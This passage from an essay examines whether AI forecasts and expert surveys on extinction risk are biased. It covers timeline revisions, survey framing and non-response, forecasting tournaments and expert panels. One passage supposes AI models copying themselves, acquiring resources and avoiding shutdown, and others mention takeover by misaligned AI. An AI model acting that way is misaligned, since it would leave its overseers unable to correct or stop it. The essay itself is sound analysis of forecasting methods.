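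Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident in his dates for the automated coder after three methods gave similar results. The group conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when it chose the inputs, though it had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did see the results of a simplified version before he set some of his inputs. In mid-2024 his AGI median had also moved from 2038 to 2035, at least partly, he thinks, because he was spending time around colleagues with shorter timelines. That influence didn't come from the public, but it wasn't new data either.

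METR's report on Anthropic was an obvious external cause of the November revision. METR's factor of 1.9, with 80% of the extra 0.9 due to AI, implied that AI had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at under 4%. A forecaster who trusts the measurement should change his mind after seeing something he considered so unlikely. Mowshowitz lists other people who revised their timelines after the same report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, but he also lists many sceptics.

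The revisions look like responses to evidence, though they also involved a good deal of judgement. The influence of readers is easier to see in the timing of publication. The group published its November update five days after METR's report, noting that it wanted to publish quickly "given the urgency of the topic" and that the modelling might contain errors. But it took nearly eight months to state plainly in the foreword that 2027 was not the median. The August update, which changed the dates only slightly, was late partly because the group was finishing a policy proposal. Warnings are less useful when they come late, and Kokotajlo had posted his longer dates on social media during 2025. Still, publishing alarming news within days and reassuring corrections after months will leave readers more alarmed than the group itself is.

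### From prediction to recommendation

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published their policy proposal, *AI 2040*, on 9 July. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Under this "Plan A", the two governments inspect each other's data centres, almost all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a business consultant's guide to the plan.

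*AI 2027*, published in 2025, contained no policy recommendations, but its authors already had policies in mind, so their move to advocacy was less abrupt than it looks. Within weeks of publication, the AI Futures Project said it might write recommendations whose outlines "shouldn't be too surprising" to anyone who had heard its podcasts. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario and led the work on Plan A, had earlier founded an organisation that campaigned for AI safety policy.

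They labelled their new scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, carefully. Its website describes Plan A as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but adds that the effects it depicts after governments adopt the plan are predictions. The distinction is honest, and it shows how much the recommendation depends on forecasting. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimate that humanity would have a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and a 25% chance if the race continued. Lifland was "very much not confident" in such figures but confident that Plan A was substantially better than most of the alternatives. Nobody can check either number, and the people who produced them want governments to adopt the plan.

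One of their forecasts does go against their interest. The authors put the chance that anything like Plan A will happen at only 3–15%, and the chance of a continued race at 25–50%. An advocate who wanted a self-fulfilling forecast would have made success sound more likely, because politicians seldom back a plan that its own authors expect to fail. Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate of Plan A's chances and discussed the reasons on a Lawfare podcast.

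The group's reputation for forecasting carries over to its plan, even though the plan isn't presented as a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander called the plan "a wish list" and not another prediction, but he introduced its authors by praising Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" and described the future it lays out as the work of "the best AI forecasters alive". The group's correct predictions about coding agents are weak evidence that it is right about a treaty with China. Alexander also mentioned that the group had moved its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because it worried that Washington policymakers would find them weird. Advocates normally tailor proposals to their audience, but readers of the group's forecasts need to know that it doesn't tailor those too. Lifland's hesitation over the disclaimer suggests that the group doesn't limit this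 tailoring to proposals.

By November, Lifland and colleagues had put the forecast and the recommendation in the same post, in which they called for a pause and then linked to Plan A. Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). His reaction suggests that he believed the forecast and cared what people did about it.

Labels help a reader accept the dates and reject the pause, but they can't show whether wanting a pause affected the dates. To judge that, a reader has to check how the group reached them. In November the group published a post with the results of several methods, and their central dates for a superhuman AI researcher ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most fell in 2027, so the headline was a fair summary. The latest date came from extrapolating how much staff at AI companies say AI speeds up their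 work, and the group warned that such reports may be too optimistic about AI. A reader who distrusts the group's motives can give that method more weight and get a later date from the same post.

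## Are surveys of AI experts biased?

Readers who distrust a small group of forecasters can turn to surveys of thousands of AI researchers, where one respondent's wishes hardly affect the result. But the two largest surveys seem to disagree. In one, more than half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In the other, only 3% named existential risk, the danger of such a catastrophe, as their greatest worry about AI. Each result suits the outlook of the people who ran the survey. Katja Grace, who led the first, thinks existential risk deserves serious investigation, while the team behind the second thinks it already gets too much attention.

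### The two surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey run in October 2023 by AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group where Grace works. The group wrote to everyone it could trace who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% (2,778 people) replied. Almost all of them estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that someone eventually builds machines that outperform humans at every task. They also answered one of three further questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

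| Probability of | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

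*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the other survey, which a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, including some social scientists who study AI, and analysed 4,260 replies. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted each of the 3,718 answers into up to three categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. Existential risk was at 3.4%. Alignment and control was at 4.0%, and covers whether AI will do what people want and stay under their control.

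### Why both results can be right

Researchers can think AI might cause extinction and still worry more about something else. Suppose every AI researcher gives extinction a 5% chance, is sure that AI will make misinformation worse, and worries most about misinformation. AI Impacts would then report a median extinction estimate of 5%, and UCL would report that nobody names existential risk as their greatest worry.

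AI Impacts' respondents answered much as UCL's did when asked about worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) reports how much concern 1,345 of them thought eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

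The UCL figure is therefore not evidence that researchers dismiss extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues go too far in inferring that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, since 51% of respondents in the same survey agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. AI Impacts' 5% likewise does not show that extinction is what researchers most want society to deal with.

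### How much the wording matters

In the first two rows of the table, the median probability of extinction from loss of control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts had assigned respondents at random and had found the same pattern in 2022, which makes it unlikely that the gap came from differences between the groups. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording when the substance is the same.

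The medians exaggerate this effect. People like round numbers, so many answers fall on exactly 5% or 10%. The share answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, but because it passed half, the median jumped from 5% to 10%. A newspaper could therefore report a shift of about one respondent in 25 as a doubling of the risk.

Wording made far more difference to timelines. In this survey, the forecast date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the date for every occupation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the time employers would need to adopt the machines should not explain the gap. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 also had gaps of more than sixty years.

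Grace and colleagues do not know why. Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that no major disruption would hold back science. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents also predicted when AI would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that seems almost impossible to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

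The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues can't tell which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the 2047 date depends partly on that choice.

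AI Impacts published all of these figures, as a neutral surveyor should. But anyone quoting the survey can choose 2047 or 2116, depending on the effect they want, without misstating anything.

Campaigners on either side could also find a headline in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 experts. In it, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some people must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

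One suspected bias is that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, which Sarma and colleagues mention as an older finding from limited data. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys at least did not repeat a fixed distance. They placed machines that can do every task 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

### Does each survey favour its makers' views?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined a 2023 invitation to take part in AI Impacts' survey after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular that some questions told respondents to assume that someone will build machines that outperform humans at every task.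 He thought almost any result based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

Dietterich was right that many researchers don't share the assumption. About a quarter of UCL's respondents rejected the idea that AGI is inevitable, and O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. But only the last question in the table makes the assumption. The other three let respondents answer 0% if they think such machines will never exist, and the median answers to those questions are at least as high, so the assumption can't explain the 5% figure.

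His other objection, that most respondents probably had not carried out a careful risk analysis, is harder to answer. The survey did not require them to justify their numbers, so a person with no settled view could enter 5%, and that answer would count as much as one based on years of thought. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because its questions were speculative and did not specify how extinction would happen.

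Grace replied to the critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She agreed that the answers are rough guesses but argued that policy always rests on guesses about the future, and that well-informed people's guesses are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. She also conceded that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying, because the questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some written comments suggest that it may be a small part. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the survey's finding.

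Critics also point to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy has supported effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so AI Impacts gains little by pleasing any funder. Much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents to make the sample more representative, and she thinks it would be "weird" to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please the funder.

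That is a good reply to the charge that AI Impacts skewed its results, but funders can influence a survey without changing the answers. A funder who cares about extinction can pay for a survey that asks about it, which gives newspapers a number to print. The journal article's acknowledgments also list Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, among many others who helped. Their help doesn't show that anything was wrong with the answers, but it does mean that the survey is not fully independent of the forecasters whose views a reader might want to check against it.

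Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has complained more broadly that such surveys mix empirical work with advocacy. Grace's FAQ gives him some support. She ran the survey partly because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. She writes that the answers disprove this, which is a finding, and that they make "a case for serious investigation of the concern", which is a mild recommendation.

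The complaint applies at least as well to the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a "corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks. They conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their data can't support that advice, because they did not ask how likely or severe any future risk was. A low-probability disaster will always rank low when people name their single greatest worry, even if it deserves a large budget.

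They also group the answers in a way that favours the same conclusion. They combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and report that nearly 25% of responses mentioned at least one of these. Their headline figure for existential risk, however, counts only one narrow category. Adding alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) to that category brings the total to 12.0%. The true figure is somewhat lower, because one answer can fall into several categories and some of these answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. Concern about powerful AI going wrong would still be a minority view, but perhaps about as common as concern about malicious use.

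Both teams also published results they had little reason to want. The UCL researchers had expected AI researchers to differ markedly from the public, but reported that the two groups largely agreed about the most important harms. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Neither team seems to have hidden or altered inconvenient answers. Any bias comes from the choice of questions and the advice added at the end.

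Outsiders can check some of this. AI Impacts has released its anonymised data, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with open code that anyone can use to summarise the answers differently. But reanalysis can't recover answers from people who didn't reply or to questions the survey didn't ask.

### Who answers?

The UCL team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the team analysed responses from 4.3%. AI Impacts' 15% response rate also includes a few people who didn't finish, but about 14% of those it reached completed the survey. With rates this low, there could be large non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't.

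Suppose that researchers who worry about extinction are three times as likely to answer as their colleagues. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Rounding up, that makes 400 worried people in every 1,000 respondents, and 600 others. To produce the 15% response rate that AI Impacts got, about 33% of worried researchers and 11% of the others must have replied. The 400 then represent about 1,210 invited researchers and the 600 about 5,450, so only 18% of those invited were worried. In general, if a share s of respondents is worried, and worried people are k times as likely to answer, the share in the whole population is

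s / (s + k(1 − s)).

With s = 0.4 and k = 3, this is 0.4/2.2, or 18%.

A much smaller response bias would shift the well-known median. In the same survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If those respondents were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, fewer than half of the invited researchers would hold that view, and the true median would be below 5%. It could still be 2% or 3%, which would be alarming for human extinction.

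UCL's main result is less sensitive to who responds. If researchers whose greatest worry was existential risk were only a third as likely to answer as others, their true share would be about 10% instead of 3.4%, which is still a small minority.

AI Impacts did much more than UCL to limit this bias. It described the subject of the survey only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to choose whether to reply based on their views on risk. In a pilot, it offered $50 to some researchers and nothing to others. Those offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered the reward to everyone. The UCL team offered no payment. It acknowledges that its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but reports no attempt to measure how unrepresentative they are.

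A vague invitation can keep people's views on AI risk from affecting who responds, but only until they open the survey. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk and so may not have opened it. Dietterich opened it but left because of what he saw. Grace says that only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that many of them had probably left before the first mention of extinction, on the third page. If everyone in that 15% would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%. That assumption is extreme, but the effect is larger than she suggests.

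Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Such people are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey just to warn about the subject. Yet their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. Even if all of them had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, removing them would leave 53% of the remaining respondents giving it at least 5%.

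This is strong evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. It does less to rule out that dismissive researchers stayed away, because they would be missing from every group of respondents, including the one that had thought little about the subject. People with no prior view are also the most likely to be influenced by the question's wording. Grace doubts that the wording inflated their answers much, even though college graduates in a forecasting study gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events. She points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

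Field's survey gives a rough idea of how far safety researchers can shift an average. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample from a Cambridge fellowship he belonged to. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27. But they made up only 9% of the sample, and leaving them out raises the overall average only from 3.13 to about 3.3. There were only about ten of them, but the result fits Grace's argument that a small group of committed people cannot have much effect on a survey of thousands.

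Among the groups that AI Impacts could compare with non-respondents, differences in response rates would bias the survey in different directions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. They expected human-level machines sooner and gave higher extinction risks, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's results more alarming. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to answer. She may be right, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell's other criticism, that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, remains valid.

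A survey by a different team suggests that the 5% median may be somewhat high. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers from two of the same conferences a similar question about extremely bad outcomes, and about 20% replied. Their median answer was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. Views may have changed by 2023, though AI Impacts' median was also 5% in 2016. But different teams have consistently found researchers optimistic about AI. UCL found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public, and the Pew Research Center's survey of 1,013 American experts also found them more optimistic than the public.

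All of these figures are now old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and Grace promised the results "soon" in October 2025, but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. Even the 2024 answers predate METR's report on Anthropic and the forecasts that followed it.

### Do respondents shade their answers?

Respondents may also report numbers they don't believe because they worry about how others will react. The best testimony on this comes from people who work on AI risk. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* is a 2021 post by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that has long warned about advanced AI. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied.

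One commenter on Bensinger's survey recalled unintentionally giving unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years to people whom high numbers might put off. The commenter noticed this only after two such conversations. In a 2020 survey of AI risk researchers, the same person felt uneasy about answering 65% to questions where respected colleagues might say 10%, because they feared making the whole community look weird. But they answered truthfully, and remembered the survey as anonymous.

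Bensinger had expected to find this kind of pressure. He suggested that people who call a danger unlikely but worth attention sound like sober scientists, while those who call it likely sound like crackpots. Pessimists might also keep quiet for fear that a panic would encourage racing or bad regulation, in which case they would be choosing what to report based on its expected effect.

If this happened often, anonymous surveys should give higher estimates than public statements. Bensinger's survey did, but three earlier anonymous surveys gave lower figures than his. One of them, with 75 respondents, found a median estimate of 10% for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Bensinger's median was 30%, even though his question covered fewer causes.

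The make-up of the two samples explains some of that gap. MIRI staff gave a median of 70%, and they made up 19% of the people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey but only 2% in the other. The other survey also had people choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal, while Bensinger let people write any number. Because of these differences, nobody can tell how much respondents shaded their answers.

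AI Impacts promised its respondents anonymity, so they had less reason than a public forecaster to worry about their reputations. Experts could still try to influence the published result by exaggerating or by declining to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they had declined. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them said they had declined because they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One feared that it would help campaigns to slow AI down, or that long-term risks would draw attention away from "systemic problems".

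## Do tournaments, expert panels and prediction markets remove the bias?

Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction markets can penalize forecasters for slanting predictions that will be checked within a few years. They do much less to discourage slanted estimates of extinction risk, because nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction.

### How each method is meant to work

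A survey respondent loses nothing by giving a slanted number. Tournament organisers use proper scoring rules, so a forecaster who exaggerates to promote a policy can expect a worse score, unless her forecast changes the outcome.

Organisers can also choose forecasters by their records. In 2011 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers in a four-year tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that they won by identifying the top 2% of their volunteers, the superforecasters, and putting them into teams. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) summarises research finding that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. People who let their politics distort their forecasts are unlikely to build such a record. But most tournament questions resolve within a year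 or two, and someone who forecasts carefully over that period may still be careless about 2100.

Some biases survive only because nobody has challenged them, so organisers may also ask people with different views to explain their forecasts to one another. Prediction markets instead use money to discourage bias. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. An activist might buy enough contracts to push the price to 60 cents, but anyone who still thinks the probability is 30% can expect to profit by selling at that price.

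### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament combined scoring, track records and argument. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus.

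The tournament had 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 on AI. The institute recruited experts by contacting laboratories, universities and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, called the resulting group "a convenience sample" in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' views on AI risk may therefore partly reflect which experts were willing to spend four months on the subject.

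Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

The institute set money aside to reward accuracy on short-run questions in 2024 and 2030, and it gave cash prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. It needed another method for questions about 2050 or 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. If those others are careful and well informed, one's best guess about their answer should be close to one's best guess about the truth. In a test Karger described with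 1,500 members of the public, people rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well on short-run questions as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

Reciprocal scoring can't correct a bias that the whole group shares. If all experts exaggerated a risk tenfold and knew that their colleagues did too, they would earn the most by including the exaggeration in their predictions. Reciprocal scoring also didn't apply to the tournament's best-known numbers. Karger explained that the main results come from a separate, unrewarded question about each person's own belief, although Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, calls the forecasts incentivised. An advocate could have predicted other people's answers honestly to earn the reward and still inflated his own estimate without losing money.

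These were the median estimates at the end, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The medians don't show how widely forecasters within each group disagree. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest.

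### Did months of argument change anyone's mind?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that "few minds were changed" during the tournament, even among the most active participants. At the start, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger put little weight even on this change, because news during the tournament could have caused it. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, though he thought those who left would not have changed their forecasts much.

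The quality of the debate varied. Karger recalled that one expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. He said some exchanges were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing". Participants have complained that the online comment threads were slow and tiring.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

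Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation that comes close to alleging bias. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. This pattern is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them.

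It is also consistent with honest disagreement. As Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris, an exponential curve and a flat line look similar at first, so people who expect very different futures can make similar forecasts for the next two years. The charge applies equally to the sceptics, because their forecasts for 2100 can't yet be checked either.

The people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risk estimates, which seems to favour the sceptics. Among AI experts, the top fifth at this task gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did better at this task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion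 Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

The superforecasters probably didn't give low estimates to justify inaction. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of AI risk differed eightfold. This agreement makes it harder to explain their forecasts by the policies they want.

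The choice of questions was less neutral. The institute left the risk of catastrophe from engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried that the forecasts might help people who wanted to cause one. It later asked about this risk privately and published the medians. The decision to leave it out may have been wise, but it was based on the possible effects of publication. The published numbers matter to readers. For example, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, while warning that they may not be correct.

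### What the concerned and the sceptical disagree about

If the tournament failed because people didn't engage with each other, a smaller and more intensive exercise should have done better. In March 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 22 people. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. (Karger gave rounder figures of 25% and 0.1% in his interview.)

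Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. Karger thought that by the end the two groups largely understood each other's arguments, but their views had barely changed. He saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. The best crux was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. One candidate was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that this finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. But they gave it only a 1% chance, so the change they expected on average was 1% of 0.9 percentage points, or less than a hundredth of a point.

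Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. For a broader set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction and AI killing at least half of humanity, their estimates were 30% and 40% respectively. These last two estimates are surprisingly close, although the question covered more than extinction and nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead.

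Karger also suspected a deeper disagreement about how fragile the world is. In the earlier tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics too. This may reflect general pessimism or optimism that affects every answer, or a reasonable belief that the risks are connected, for instance because AI could help someone make a pathogen. The forecasts alone don't show which explanation is right.

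Adversarial collaborations can be useful even when the participants fail to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) finds that scholars who completed one usually understood the problem better afterwards, though there was seldom a clear winner. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the version of the institute's study that Rosenberg published with colleagues, is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", which fairly describes its findings.

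### Asking for odds instead of percentages

In the 2022 project, the institute asked 912 members of the public, all college graduates, for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute first showed them ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to give the chance of extinction in the form "1-in-X". The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

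The institute changed both the answer format and the examples, so this comparison can't show which mattered more. A later test suggests that the examples had a large effect. When the institute removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have had no number in mind and meant only that extinction is about as unlikely as anything can be.

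Percentages can mislead in the other direction, because people rarely use them for chances below 1%. Karger mentioned that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

Asking for odds instead of percentages may shift the estimates of experts and superforecasters much less than the public's, because they have usually thought more about probability. But as of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with either group. Even a shift a thousandth as large as the public's would change their estimates by a factor of 750, far more than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters. Until someone does the experiment, an advocate can ask for percentages in the hope of a frightening estimate, or for odds in the hope of a reassuring one,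 without lying or choosing biased respondents.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys 339 experts repeatedly. Most of its questions concern measurable developments, so the institute can score early answers and learn which experts to trust on later questions. The panel also reaches people who would not normally join a forecasting platform, which should reduce the influence of enthusiasts.

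So far the panel has forecast less dramatic change than the leaders of AI companies have. In the first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, leaving about half for moderate. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, has been surprised by how few experts in its studies expect the transformation that company leaders describe. He wants to recruit more people who do, to compare the two schools of thought. That would make a better test, but it also shows how much a panel's median depends on who is invited.

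A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the "slow" scenario was already very fast. In it, AI could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load the dishwasher. Respondents who expected less had no lower option to choose. Calling this scenario "slow" might also have suggested that faster progress was normal.

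One of the report's authors replied that respondents had to choose only the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. He added that the panel answered many other questions that did not rely on these descriptions. His reply addresses the objection about the missing option better than the one about the label. A label can influence an answer even when the forecast later proves right, so the objection still stands even though progress in 2026 has made the programming part of the scenario look less extreme.

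A second complaint led to a correction. To make the question scorable, the institute had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back at the end of 2030, but it reported the answers as probabilities. One expert might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it. Another might answer 23% because they are certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Only the first expert thinks unmistakably rapid progress is possible. In December 2025 the institute reworded the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

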